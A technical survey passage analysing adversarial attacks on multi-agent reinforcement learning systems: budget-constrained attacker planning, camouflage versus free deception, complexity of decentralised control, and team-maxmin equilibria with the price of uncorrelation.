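Many table entries describe situations that can never occur. At the start, both budgets are 10. After one step, attacker 1 can have spent 0, 2, 3 or 5 and attacker 2 can have spent 0, 1 or 2, so only 12 of the 121 combinations of remaining budgets are possible. Building the table forward from the start and then solving it backward cuts the number of entries over the five steps from 5,445 to 1,962.

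Such savings do not help much in larger systems. Ten victims with ten states each have 10¹⁰ joint states, and five attackers with budgets of 10 have 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations of unspent budgets. The table has about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ entries for each time step, and each entry has up to 10²⁵ joint attacks, although most of them would exceed the attackers' budgets. Pooling the budgets would make the table about 3,000 times smaller, but it would still have some 500 billion entries because most of the growth comes from the victims' joint states.

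### The experiment

Lu and colleagues ran the all-time algorithm with two attackers, two victims and five steps, using the budgets and costs above. Under the optimal attack, the victims earned 51% of what they would have earned without an attack. This was 61% of what they earned when the attackers picked a joint attack at random at each step, so the random attack left them with about 84% of their reward without an attack. Planning therefore roughly tripled their loss, from 16% to 49%.

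It is unclear how much of this gain comes from good timing. Attacker 2 spends 1 unit of budget per victim per step, so attacking both victims in all five steps uses exactly 10, its whole budget. If one attacker is enough to fool a victim, attacker 2 can carry out the whole attack alone, and no attacker has to save budget for later steps. The paper does not specify how many attackers are needed to fool a victim.

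The other experiment in the same paper suggests that one attacker was not always enough. In that experiment, attackers with per-step budgets left the victims only 28% of their reward, even though they could not choose the delusions. Attackers who could choose the delusions and fool both victims at every step should have done at least as well, since the paper describes a single ring and a single reward function for both experiments. Unless an unreported setting differed, the attacks in the all-time experiment must either have needed both attackers or have failed fairly often.

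If every deception needs both attackers, attacker 1's budget is scarce. Attacking both victims costs it 5 per step, so it can do that in only two of the five steps. It can help with at most five of the ten possible deceptions, by attacking victim 2 at every step. This limit would be consistent with the victims keeping about half their reward, but a high failure rate could also leave them with about half.

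The random attack also has weaknesses unrelated to timing. If it chooses evenly among the 144 joint attacks, a third of its target delusions match the victim's true place and so don't deceive the victim, and a quarter of the time neither attacker attacks a given victim. A greedy attack with the same budgets and information would be a more useful baseline. Haroon and colleagues similarly compared their single jammer with a one-step rule that sees the same state, to isolate the value of timing.

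### Approximate plans

The attackers' problem belongs to the wider class of decision processes with a limit on total cost. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study agents whose running cost must never exceed a budget, such as a car that must not run out of fuel. They show that the agent can act optimally if it knows only the current state, the time and how much it has spent so far, not when it spent it. The agent also gains nothing by randomizing its actions.

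Ignoring past spending can be arbitrarily bad. In one example with a single state, the first step uses up the whole budget half the time, and the second step offers a large reward that requires the whole budget. An agent that checks its remaining budget collects the reward half the time, while one that doesn't check gets nothing because it can never safely take the reward.

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. If each step offers an item with its own value and cost, choosing when to spend is the knapsack problem again, with steps in place of victims. A single attacker with a single victim can therefore face a hard timing problem if the cost of attacking changes over time, for example as the victim moves closer or further away. If the cost stays the same, the budget is a number of attacks and the table remains small.

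The problem is hard because the agent might have spent many different totals. With 15 steps and arbitrary decimal costs, there can be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals, and the exact method took about a minute. McMahan and Zhu round costs down to multiples of a small unit, so that many totals become equal. With rounding set to allow at most 10% overspending, their method handled 100 steps in about two seconds. The resulting plan is at least as good as the best plan within the budget, but it may overspend by up to the permitted margin.

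A drone cannot use more charge than its battery holds. It can stay within its limit by planning as if its budget were slightly smaller, but then its plan is guaranteed only to match the best plan for that smaller budget, which can be much worse. In the example with A and B, an attacker with 0.99 units instead of 1 can no longer join the attack worth 10. In McMahan and Zhu's tests on random problems, however, the version that kept to the budget did nearly as well as the one that could overspend.

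Approximating an optimal attack takes longer when attackers have separate budgets. When no cost is negative, the guaranteed running time grows with the cube of the number of steps for one budget, the fifth power for two budgets, and the eleventh power for five. A pooled budget counts as one, no matter how many attackers share it.

For one budget, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a method that stays strictly within the limit and gets as close to the optimum as desired. This method does not extend to several budgets. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers any fixed number of budgets, but the plan may exceed each by a small amount.

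Attackers can always keep within their budgets by doing nothing, so McMahan and Zhu's proof that it is NP-hard even to find a plan that keeps within two budgets does not apply to them. That proof uses a problem in which every action uses up some budget. Attackers do face a weaker obstacle if every deception needs both A and B, because choosing when to attack can then amount to a knapsack problem with two separate weight limits. Computer scientists have long known that, unless P = NP, no method for that problem can stay within both limits and come arbitrarily close to the optimum while its running time grows only polynomially with the precision.

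Another approach requires attackers to keep to their budgets only on average, which lets linear programming find the optimum efficiently. Suppose p is 0.5 in the example with A and B. A could attack now half the time and also join B whenever the later opportunity arises. A would then spend one unit on average, and the expected damage would be 2 + 5 = 7. But a quarter of the time A would spend two units, which is more than its budget. The best plan within the real budgets does damage of 5. The average-budget solution is therefore unsafe as a plan, but its damage is a useful upper bound, because no plan within the real budgets can do more.

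None of these methods reduces the number of joint states, which is 10¹⁰ for the ten victims above. For systems of that size, attackers have to learn an approximate rule. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) does so for an attack on driving policies and includes the remaining budget in the attacker's observations.

### One step at a time

The simplest way to avoid a large table is to choose the best attack for the current step without planning ahead. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) attacks teams of simulated agents this way, changing both what the agents observe and what they do. The attacker uses the victims' critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given set of actions. At each step, the attacker searches for the small perturbations that lower this estimate the most.

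Guo and his co-authors acknowledge that this is short-sighted. A better attacker might accept less damage now in order to lure the victims into a trap. They nevertheless offer a bound on the loss from not planning ahead. If the critic's estimates are never wrong by more than ε, the victims' value under the one-step attack exceeds their value under the best possible attack by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

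where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With the γ of 0.85 used in the experiments, this is about 13 times the critic's largest error.

The bound cannot be right as it stands. It implies that the one-step attack is optimal when the critic is perfect, since ε is then zero. But suppose the attacker can send a victim to one of two places. At the first, the victim will earn 5 whatever the attacker does. At the second, it will earn 6 if left alone and nothing if attacked. A critic that perfectly predicts the victim's earnings without further attacks gives the first place the lower value, so the one-step attacker sends the victim there. An attacker that planned ahead would send the victim to the second place and attack it there, leaving it with nothing.

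The error comes from a term that the proof drops "for simplicity". This term grows with the damage, which is the difference between the victims' value without an attack and their value under the one-step attack, so it is small only if the attack does little harm. In the paper's simulations, the teams lost at most 9.9% of their reward, but with γ at 0.85 the missing term would still allow a gap more than five times as large as the damage.

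Even a corrected bound would not cover all-time budgets. Guo and colleagues limit the size of each perturbation but not the total over time, so their attacker never has a reason to save any of its budget for later. With an all-time budget, the same approach would make A attack immediately.

A one-step rule can take saving into account if it assigns a value to each unit of an attacker's budget and attacks only when the damage is worth more than the budget used. Solving the average-budget problem gives such values. In the example, however, A's unit is worth 10p while B still has its unit and zero once B has spent it. A single fixed value for each attacker is therefore not enough, because the values would have to change whenever another attacker spends.

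## How much do separate budgets and other limits weaken attackers compared with one omniscient attacker?

Limits can only remove plans that a group of attackers could otherwise carry out. Suppose two groups face the same victims, with the same pair costs and the same rule for turning spending into deception. If the first group can carry out every plan that the second can, its best plan does at least as much damage. This lets us rank many kinds of attacker by their maximum damage without calculating it.

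### Which attackers can copy which

Attackers with an all-time budget of b times the number of steps can carry out any attack that a per-step budget of b allows, because spending up to b at every step never exceeds the all-time budget. Attackers with a pooled budget can carry out any attack that separate budgets adding up to the same total allow. An attacker with no limits can carry out all of these attacks.

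For some pairs of limits, which one weakens attackers more depends on the game. For example, a pooled per-step budget lets a well-placed attacker use what a badly placed one can't, while separate all-time budgets let each attacker wait for a better moment.

The omniscient attacker fits into this order only if its uniform cost is low enough. In the earlier example with A and B, where separate budgets allow damage of 14.5, the four pair costs are 1, 2, 1 and 1. Suppose an omniscient attacker has the combined budget of 2 and a uniform cost of 1.25 per victim, the average of the pair costs. It can fool victim 1 for certain and victim 2 with probability 0.6, which does damage of 13.6, less than A and B do. To guarantee an upper bound on the damage for all budgets and rewards, the uniform cost must be no higher than the lowest pair cost.

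The order also applies only to attackers of the same kind. In the 2023 experiments by Lu and colleagues, attackers with per-step budgets did more damage than those with all-time budgets. This does not contradict the order, because the two experiments used different budgets, costs and rules for a successful attack.

### What pooling adds

If A and B could pool their budgets, B could spend a full unit on victim 2 while A spent a unit on victim 1. Both victims would then certainly be wrong, and the damage would rise from 14.5 to 16, the most any attacker could do in that example even without a budget limit.

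A and B could reach 16 without a common budget if half a unit were moved from A to B before the attack. With 2 units in total, separate budgets don't reduce the damage as long as A holds at most 1 unit. Each further unit held by A instead of B reduces the damage by 3.

Three conditions make the difference between separate and pooled budgets disappear in the last step, if effort adds up as in the proportional rule:

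- The separate budgets are large enough to fool every victim for certain.
- Each victim costs the same for every attacker, though some victims may cost more than others.
- The attackers with the lowest costs already hold enough of the total budget to carry out the best pooled plan.

The second condition is not enough for all-or-nothing attacks. If attacking a victim takes 1 unit of budget and a single attacker must supply all of it, two attackers with half a unit each cannot attack that victim, although they could with a pooled budget.

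In the worst case, separate budgets weaken attackers greatly. Suppose ten attackers have equal budgets, but only one of them can reach any victims. Pooling the budgets gives that attacker ten times as much to spend, which can do ten times the damage. In the last step under the proportional rule, m attackers with equal budgets can always do at least 1/m of the pooled damage. Each attacker can spend 1/m of what the best pooled plan assigns to it. No attacker then exceeds its own budget, because 1/m of the pool is one attacker's budget, and the attack does 1/m of the damage. Unequal budgets remove this guarantee, because the only attacker that can reach the victims might have almost no budget.

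The benefit of being able to save budget also varies widely. If only one of five steps offers a chance to do harm, an attacker that can save has up to five times as much budget to use on that step. On the ring with the 2024 rewards, the difference is small. In one example, the victim is at place 0 with two steps left, and a single attacker can choose the delusion but needs 1 unit to fool the victim. With half a unit per step, the attacker does about 6.3 damage. If it can instead use one unit at any time, it saves everything for the last step and does about 6.8.

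In their 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues proposed their attackers as an alternative to the usual omniscient attacker, but they did not measure how much weaker these attackers are. They compared the optimal attack only with a random attack and with no attack, not with a central attacker or a pooled budget.

Their experiments would probably have shown little difference between separate and pooled budgets anyway. If neighbouring places are one unit apart, budget is scarce in the per-step experiment only when both victims are at place 1. Both attackers are equally far from that place, so a unit of budget has the same effect there whichever attacker uses it, and pooling would not increase the damage in any state.

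In the all-time experiment, pooling the budgets again adds nothing if one attacker is enough to fool a victim. If every deception needs both attackers, a pooled budget would allow six deceptions instead of five. A better test would give most of the budget to attackers that are far from the victims.

*The Division of Assets in Multiagent Systems* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides distribute forces between two battlefields and the larger force wins each one. One side's forces are split between two players, who decide independently how to distribute their shares. Divided forces can never guarantee more than united forces, but some divisions guarantee just as much.

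Suppose the team has 42 units and the enemy has 50. The paper's results imply that the team does as well as a single commander if the weaker player has 9 units, but worse if that player has only 7, so a more even division can be better. A single commander would choose at random among sending 0, 8, 16, 24, 32 or 40 units to the first battlefield. Two players can produce the same totals if one picks 0 or 8 and the other picks 0, 16 or 32, but a player with 7 units can't send 8. A unit counts the same whoever sends it, so the loss comes entirely from the players' separate random choices, not from pair costs.

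### One disguise for all victims

The camouflage papers by Lu and colleagues measure how much attackers are weakened by a limit on what they can make victims believe. In a camouflage attack, the attackers change the appearance of things they control, including themselves, without interfering with anyone's sensors. For example, a stealth aircraft looks absent on radar, and a worthless object made to look valuable can draw fire away from a real target.

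Camouflage is probably easier than tampering with each victim's observations, but every victim sees the same disguise, so the attackers can't deceive different victims in different ways. The papers compare camouflage with a "state perception attack", in which the attackers freely choose what each victim falsely perceives.

The theorem limits how much the attackers lose in a single step by using camouflage instead of free deception. Let fᵢ(x) be victim i's expected reward under disguise x, and let xᵢ* be the disguise that hurts victim i most. With free deception, the attackers can use xᵢ* against each victim i, which reduces the victims' total expected reward to Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ*). With camouflage, they must use the same x for every victim, so the total is at least that large.

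For the upper limit, suppose the attackers pick the disguise that is worst for one particular victim j and show it to everybody. Victim j loses as much as under free deception. Each other victim i keeps an extra fᵢ(xⱼ*) − fᵢ(xᵢ*), which the theorem assumes is at most some constant Cᵢⱼ. Adding up these extras gives the most the attackers can lose by building the disguise around victim j. They can choose the best j, so

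reward under camouflage ≤ reward under free deception + minⱼ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ

The bound is useful only when the constants are small, meaning that a disguise that badly hurts one victim also badly hurts the others. The theorem assumes that the victims share the same rewards, possible moves and policy, that they act independently, and that the attackers have unlimited budgets. It covers only one step, so small losses could still build up over a longer game.

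In three experiments, Lu and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack over five steps. The table gives the victims' reward as a share of what they would have earned without an attack.

| Game | Victims | Attackers | Camouflage | Free deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of three places | 2 | 2 | 34.4% | 33.1% |
| 2×2 board | 2 | 1 | 47.3% | 43.6% |
| 3×3 board | 3 | 2 | 39.0% | 16.7% |

On the ring and the small board, camouflage does at least 93% of the damage that free deception does. On the larger board it does only 73%, and the victims keep more than twice as much reward as under free deception. Lu and his co-authors conclude that camouflage "can rival" free deception and call the difference in reward not significant, which is fair for the ring and the small board but not for the larger board.

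Camouflage on the ring rotates the whole ring, so all victims misjudge their position by the same number of places. This is an easy case for camouflage because either wrong rotation does nearly as much harm as the worst lie. Suppose one victim is at place 0 and another at place 2 in the last step. Together they get 18.06 without an attack, 3.72 under the best rotation and 3.12 under free deception. The difference of 0.6 between the two attacks is exactly the theorem's bound for this case.

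A disguise that makes all victims believe they are in the same place, which is the case the theorem is written for, would be much less effective on the same ring. With three victims at three different places, any such belief is true for one of them, and that victim makes the right move. In the last step, the three would keep about 43% of their reward, compared with 21% under the best rotation and 19% under free deception. How much sharing a disguise weakens the attack therefore depends on what the disguise can change, how many victims there are, and how they are spread out.

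The published ring percentages are hard to reproduce. Backward calculation with the published rewards and movement probabilities, averaged over all starting places, gives about 16% under free deception and 18% under camouflage. If the first of the five steps passes without an attack, these rise to about 32% and 34%, close to the published figures, so the published totals may include an unattacked step. The two attacks differ by less than two percentage points in both calculations. A figure of 16% would also be consistent with the 28% in the 2023 ring experiment, where attackers with limited budgets seemed to do better than unlimited ones.

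On the 3×3 board, a victim earns 5 for entering an ordinary square, 10 for the middle square of the top row, and 1 for a square with an attacker on it. The attackers sit on the other two squares of the middle column and disguise their positions. If victims must move at every step and are equally likely to start on any square, the worst possible routes would leave them about 16% of their unattacked reward. Free deception comes close to this minimum, at 16.7%, because it can send each victim towards an attacker from wherever that victim stands, while a single false picture of the board has to mislead three victims in different positions.

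The larger board has more squares, more victims and more attackers than the small one, so the experiments don't show which of these differences matters most. The small-board result is also an average over the attacker's possible positions, while the attackers on the larger board stay on two fixed squares. Adding victims one at a time on the same board would separate these effects.

A fourth example in the longer manuscript has two agents whose rewards depend on each other's actions. The game has two states, and the disguise makes each look like the other. In the last step this lowers the agents' combined reward from 2 to 0 in one state and from 3 to 1 in the other, and free deception cannot lower it further. But the second agent takes the same action in both states, so only the first agent's beliefs matter, and an attacker who needs to fool only one agent loses nothing by having only one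 disguise.

Camouflage may work less well against victims that work as a team. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack called Misalign, which disrupts cooperation by making team members' observations disagree. Camouflage can't do this because it looks the same to every victim. The theorem doesn't cover such teams, because it adds up the victims' losses separately.

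### Disguises during training

Lu and colleagues also study camouflage while the victims are still learning. The attackers stop before the victims use their policies, but by then the victims have learned a false picture of their environment.

In the one-time version, the attackers disguise the victims' states at a single step in every training episode. The victims then learn wrong transition probabilities into and out of that step, and wrong rewards for their actions at it. In an experiment with two victims and seven steps, such an attack lowered the expected total reward from one starting state by about 28.5%. The probabilities of each false appearance were drawn at random, subject to every state being equally likely to be imitated. Optimising them might do more damage.

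In the permutation version, the attackers swap the appearances of the states in the same way throughout training. Lu and his co-authors prove that the victims calculate the correct values but attach them to the wrong states. Training therefore converges as usual, and a victim that checked only whether its estimates had stopped changing would not detect the attack. The harm begins when the true appearances return and the victim applies the policy for one state in another.

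For both versions, the manuscript proves the same kind of bound as for a single step. If the training attack that is worst for one victim is nearly as bad for the others, using one attack for all of them weakens the attackers only slightly. The experiments compare the trained victims only with victims that were not attacked, so they do not measure the difference between camouflage and free deception during training.

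### Where more budget stops helping

Separate budgets can weaken attackers only while budget is scarce. How soon it stops being scarce varies a good deal between games.

In the 3×3 test by Lu and colleagues, attackers with a shared budget of 6 did as much damage as attackers with no limit. Separate budgets of 2 for the attacker in the centre and 3 for the one on the bottom row would also be enough to do this. With 2.5 each, the total would be the same, but the disguise that uses the most budget would succeed only 83% of the time for the bottom attacker, and the centre attacker would have half a unit it couldn't use. A test of separate budgets on this board would be informative in that range.

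The 2026 journal version of the camouflage work adds a comparison between camouflage and free deception when both have cost limits. The conclusion in its abstract is still that camouflage can rival free deception.

The single attacker in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* also reaches a limit, but for a different reason. It makes its victim mistake one of two equally likely training environments for the other. A victim that knew the attacker always swapped the two could reverse the swap, so the attacker decides at random whether to swap them. The victim is allowed to know the probabilities.

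Making the first environment look like the second has a cost of 1.5, and the reverse has a cost of 2. The budget limits the average cost. As the budget grows, the victim learns less about which environment it is in, until its best option is a compromise policy. At that point it has lost 44.3% of its unattacked value, and a larger budget does no further harm.

The damage reaches this maximum at a budget of 0.711. Hiding the difference completely would take a budget of at least 0.75, the average amount needed to always show the second environment. The attacker needs slightly less because the little information that remains doesn't help the victim choose a better policy. A second version of the attack minimises the victim's information instead of directly maximising the damage. It needs a budget of 0.7285 to reach the same maximum because it uses a little of that budget to hide things that don't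 affect the victim's decision.

The two curves level off because the camouflage attackers run out of useful disguises and the single training-time attacker runs out of useful information to hide. Neither curve shows what happens when several attackers have separate budgets. But pooling budgets can't help attackers who could already do the maximum damage with separate ones.

Some limits still weaken attackers in larger systems. Safety violations by a simulated running robot kept rising as Zhu and colleagues attacked more of the six agents that control it. This held for all four learning methods they tested, so an attacker that could reach only some of the agents was at a disadvantage. However, this limit is on how many agents an attacker can reach, and a larger budget wouldn't help an attacker with no access to the rest.

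### When the attackers have to learn

The ranking of attackers assumes that each one follows its optimal plan. An attacker that has to learn by trial and error may never find that plan, and a central attacker has more to learn.

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Attacks for Multi-Channel Communications* (Dong, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) compares a team of learning jammers with a single one under the same power limits. Each member chose one radio channel and a power level, based on the signal quality at the previous step. The members learned separately, without exchanging information. The team reduced the quality of the victims' signal more than the single jammer did, and its training was more stable.

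The likely reason is that a central controller has many more options to learn about. With ten channels and five power levels, one jammer has 50 possible actions. A central controller choosing for four jammers has to learn about 50⁴ = 6.25 million combinations, while four separate learners have 50 actions each. The central controller could in principle choose the same actions as the separate learners, but it first has to find that combination among the millions.

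A trained central attacker is an unreliable worst case because, if it is poorly trained, a group of attackers with less information and less freedom can do more harm. Separate attackers cannot exceed the damage done by an optimal central attacker, so only that damage, or a calculated upper bound on it, is a reliable limit.

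## What do attackers lose when they cannot share information or random choices?

The groups of attackers described so far follow one plan, as a single decision-maker would. They can do this without exchanging messages if the victims' policies are fixed and every attacker sees the full state and everyone's remaining budget. Backward calculation gives them a best joint attack for each step, state and set of budgets, so they have no reason to randomise. Each attacker can store a copy of the table of these attacks before the mission, then look up the current entry and carry out its own part.

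The table must list a single joint attack for each entry, because attackers who break ties separately may carry out parts of different plans. The attackers don't have to report their spending, because any attacker that knows the starting budgets and has watched the states so far can work out from the table what the others have spent.

Lu and colleagues call their attackers distributed, but only the attackers' resources are distributed. A single calculation chooses every joint attack, using the full state and all the unspent budgets. Real attackers may not all have this information.

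### Private information

Suppose one of two victims is exposed, each with probability one half. A strike does damage of 8 if both attackers hit the exposed victim, and otherwise does nothing. Attacker A sees which victim is exposed, but B does not. If A can send B a single bit, the damage is 8. Without a message, B picks the right victim half the time whatever rule it follows, so the average damage is 4. With ten equally likely victims, it would be 0.8. A coin toss that both attackers can see would not help, because the result is independent of which victim is exposed.

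Attackers can sometimes communicate through their actions. If the same victim stays exposed for two steps and B can see whom A hits, the expected damage is 4 in the first step and 8 in the second. The total is 12, compared with 16 if they could exchange messages and 8 if B learned nothing. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, distinguish such indirect communication from direct messages.

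A's private information matters here only because chance decides which victim is exposed. If nothing were random, the attackers could work out in advance what each of them would see. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. It treats a team as one player who forgets what it knew a moment ago, just as B acts without knowing what A saw. When such a player faces no opponent and plays optimally, forgetting can hurt it only if there are chance events or if it cannot tell whether it has already faced the same decision. Attackers with a clock can always tell.

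The general model for a group with private information is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As in a Markov game, the joint action determines the probabilities of the next state, but all members share one reward, which for attackers is the victims' reward with the sign reversed. After each step, every attacker receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state. A local policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations an attacker might receive, and a joint plan is one local policy for each attacker.

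An attacker's whole sequence of observations matters because old observations help it guess the current state and what the others are about to do. This makes the number of plans enormous. For example, suppose two attackers each have two possible actions and two possible observations over five steps, and the first action comes before any observation. Each attacker has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible histories and 2³¹, or about 2 billion, local policies. Together they have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint plans.

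No method can avoid this growth in every case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proves that, with two or more agents and fewer steps than states, the problem is complete for the class NEXP. This class contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. An ordinary Markov decision process can be solved in polynomial time. An NP-hardness result would rule out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved. But P ≠ NEXP has been proved, so no polynomial-time method can solve every Dec-POMDP.

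The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge board when only certain tiles may lie next to each other. The environment shows each of two agents a random square, and each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's. The agents lose if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their squares are neighbors and their tiles may not lie next to each other. They can be sure of never losing only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole board. A few binary digits can specify the size of an enormous board, so a short problem can require an exponentially long solution.

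The difficulty remains even if the agents' observations together always reveal the full state, so attackers who collectively see everything can still face it. Regular communication helps a good deal. Bernstein and colleagues mention a tractable method from 1982 for agents who share what they know at every step, even if the information arrives one step late. A later method works when agents share only every K steps, but its table grows doubly exponentially with K.

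Goldman and Zilberstein identify easier classes of the problem, some of them solvable in polynomial time. In every class they consider, adding direct or indirect communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged. But when messages are free, instant and unlimited, attackers who share everything they see act as one decision-maker again.

### An opponent who responds

Random choices cannot increase the damage as long as the victims' policies are fixed. A group that chooses at random among several joint plans does the average damage of those plans, so the most damaging plan does at least as much. This is also true when the attackers have private information. Random choices can help when the opponent can learn the attackers' habits and adapt.

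Suppose a defender sends a convoy down one of three roads, and two attackers stop it only if both are waiting on that road. The defender knows how the attackers make their choices, but not the outcome of any random draw. If the attackers always choose the same road, the convoy avoids it. If they pick one road at random and both go there, they succeed 1/3 of the time. They cannot do better, because the defender can also choose at random. If each attacker picks a road at random independently, both are on the convoy's road only 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the time.

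Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the standard solution for a team whose members choose independently. For n players, of whom the last is the opponent, the team can guarantee itself

v = max over s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ of min over aₙ of E[U(s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, aₙ)]

Here sᵢ gives the probabilities with which member i takes each of its actions, aₙ is the opponent's action, and U is the team's payoff. The members agree on these probabilities in advance, but each draws its action independently. The opponent then picks the response that is worst for the team. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the team plays a best strategy of this kind, and the opponent plays a strategy such that no single player can gain by deviating. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the proof that such an equilibrium exists to more general games, including some with continuous choices.

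Other equilibria can be much worse for the team. If both attackers always wait on road 1 and the convoy takes road 2, they never succeed, yet neither can improve the outcome by moving alone. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example with two attackers and two actions each. Attackers therefore benefit from agreeing on probabilities in advance, even when they must make their random choices separately.

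*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) defines two stronger versions of the equilibrium for games with several moves. In one, the team members draw a joint plan at random before play and then follow it without further contact. In the other, they can also exchange private information during play. More coordination never hurts the team, so its value with messages is at least as high as with shared randomness alone, which is at least as high as with neither.

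The road example shows all three levels if a scout joins the attackers. The scout sees which road the convoy takes but cannot help stop it. If the scout can message the others in time, the attackers always succeed. Without messages, its knowledge is useless, and the attackers succeed 1/3 of the time with shared randomness and 1/9 of the time without it. Celli and Gatti use the same construction, with a "spy", for any number of attackers and places.

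Shared randomness is much easier to arrange than messages. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, describes a team that writes its joint plans on paper, seals them in envelopes and picks one at random just before the game. The members can pick the same envelope without talking if each feeds the time on a common clock into the same random number generator. The opponent can read a clock too, so the attackers have to keep the rest of the procedure secret. Drones could carry the same secret list of random numbers. Attackers are most likely to lack shared randomness if they never prepared together or if the defender has captured their list. Messages during the attack are more vulnerable, since a defender may jam them or use them to locate the sender.

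The loss also depends on which side adapts to the other. If the defender has to fix its probabilities first, at least one road has a probability of 1/3 or more, and both attackers can go there without shared randomness. Farina works through the same game with two places. The independent team gets 1/4 if the opponent responds to its strategy and 1/2 if the team responds to the opponent's. A trained victim whose policy no longer changes is like a defender who has to commit first, even if the policy itself is random.

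These definitions also assume that all the attackers want the same outcome. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) finds this assumption throughout earlier work on such games. Analyzing two jammers who each care about a different target would require a different theory.

### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico and colleagues measure the loss with the price of uncorrelation. This is the team's value with shared randomness divided by its value without, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For n players with m actions each, the price can be as high as

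mⁿ⁻²

where n includes the opponent. With three players and three roads this gives 3, the ratio of 1/3 to 1/9.

The worst case is the road game extended to m roads and n − 1 attackers, all of whom must match the opponent's choice. With shared randomness, they succeed with probability 1/m. If they choose independently, let gᵢ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that they assign to road i. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the averages add up to 1 over all the roads because each attacker's probabilities do. The gᵢ therefore add up to at most 1, so some road has a gᵢ of at most 1/m. If the opponent takes that road, the attackers all match with probability at most 1/mⁿ⁻¹. Uniform random choices achieve this bound, so shared randomness makes success mⁿ⁻² times as likely.

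The loss is never greater than this, because independent players can partly imitate any coordinated strategy. One member takes each action as often as it would under the coordinated strategy, and every other member chooses evenly among the actions it sometimes takes under that strategy. If the coordinated strategy uses a joint action with probability p, the first member plays its part with probability at least p, and each of the other n − 2 members does so with probability at least 1/m. The joint action therefore occurs with probability at least p/mⁿ⁻². Since no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least 1/mⁿ⁻² of its value against every response.

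When two attackers cannot coordinate, their success falls by a factor of at most m, the number of actions. For five attackers and ten places, the factor can reach 10,000, with success falling from one in ten to one in 100,000. Basilico and colleagues note that m can be replaced by the number of actions the attackers use in their coordinated strategy, so if the five attackers randomise between only two of the ten places, the factor is at most 16.

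This simple imitation is useful because finding the best independent strategy is NP-hard. The attackers' probabilities multiply, as they did when attackers divided budgets before the last step. Even computing an arbitrary exact equilibrium is hard, according to *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026). With shared randomness, a single-move game becomes a linear programme, although its size grows exponentially with the number of attackers.

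Private information makes the problem hard again in games with several moves. In the method from *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the exponent in the bound on computation grows with the amount of information that team members do not share.

### When the loss is smaller

A ratio can make a small loss look large. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, measure the difference instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, their bound implies that k attackers who can guarantee v with shared randomness lose at most

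v · (1 − m¹⁻ᵏ)

without it. In the road game this is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, exactly the drop from 1/3 to 1/9. Attackers who succeed only 2% of the time with shared randomness can never lose more than two percentage points.

At the other extreme, attackers who can always do maximum damage with shared randomness lose nothing without it. Every plan they randomize over must do maximum damage against every response, so they can agree on one of those plans and use it each time.

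The loss also depends on what happens when coordination fails. In the road game, a lone attacker on the right road does no damage. The table shows the expected damage if a lone attacker does some damage instead, with the damage from both attackers together set at 1.

| Damage by a lone attacker on the right road | With shared randomness | Without shared randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
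| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

When a lone attacker does half the damage that two do together, the attackers' effects add up and shared randomness doesn't help. When either attacker can do all the damage alone, they should cover two roads instead of meeting on one. Independent attackers can mostly do this by dividing the roads. A goes to road 1 with probability 0.62 and otherwise to road 2, while B goes to road 3 with probability 0.62 and otherwise to road 2. Each road then has an attacker on it about 62% of the time.

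*Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) studies a larger class of games in which failure is only partial. A team sends traffic through a road network while interceptors raise the cost of some roads but cannot close them. In one version, each road's cost counts only once for members who travel together. The price of uncorrelation then grows at most in proportion to the number of team members or the number of roads that would have to close to cut off the destination, whichever is smaller.

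In the simplest example, the team chooses among m separate roads. With five members and ten roads, the price is about 4.1, compared with 10,000 in the general worst case. The 4.1 is the average number of different roads that five members use when they choose independently, and it is accurate only if an interceptor adds a very large cost. If the interceptor only doubles the cost of a road from 1 to 2, members who always take one agreed road have a cost of 2, compared with 1.1 under shared randomness, so the price is at most about 1.8.

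Average losses in randomly generated games are smaller still. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games of each size, with random payoffs between 0 and 1. With two team members and one opponent, the ratio of the team's payoff with coordination to its payoff without it settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, a loss of about 13%. The ratio stayed close to 1 even with four team members. In one class of games, modelled on price competition between firms, coordination seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

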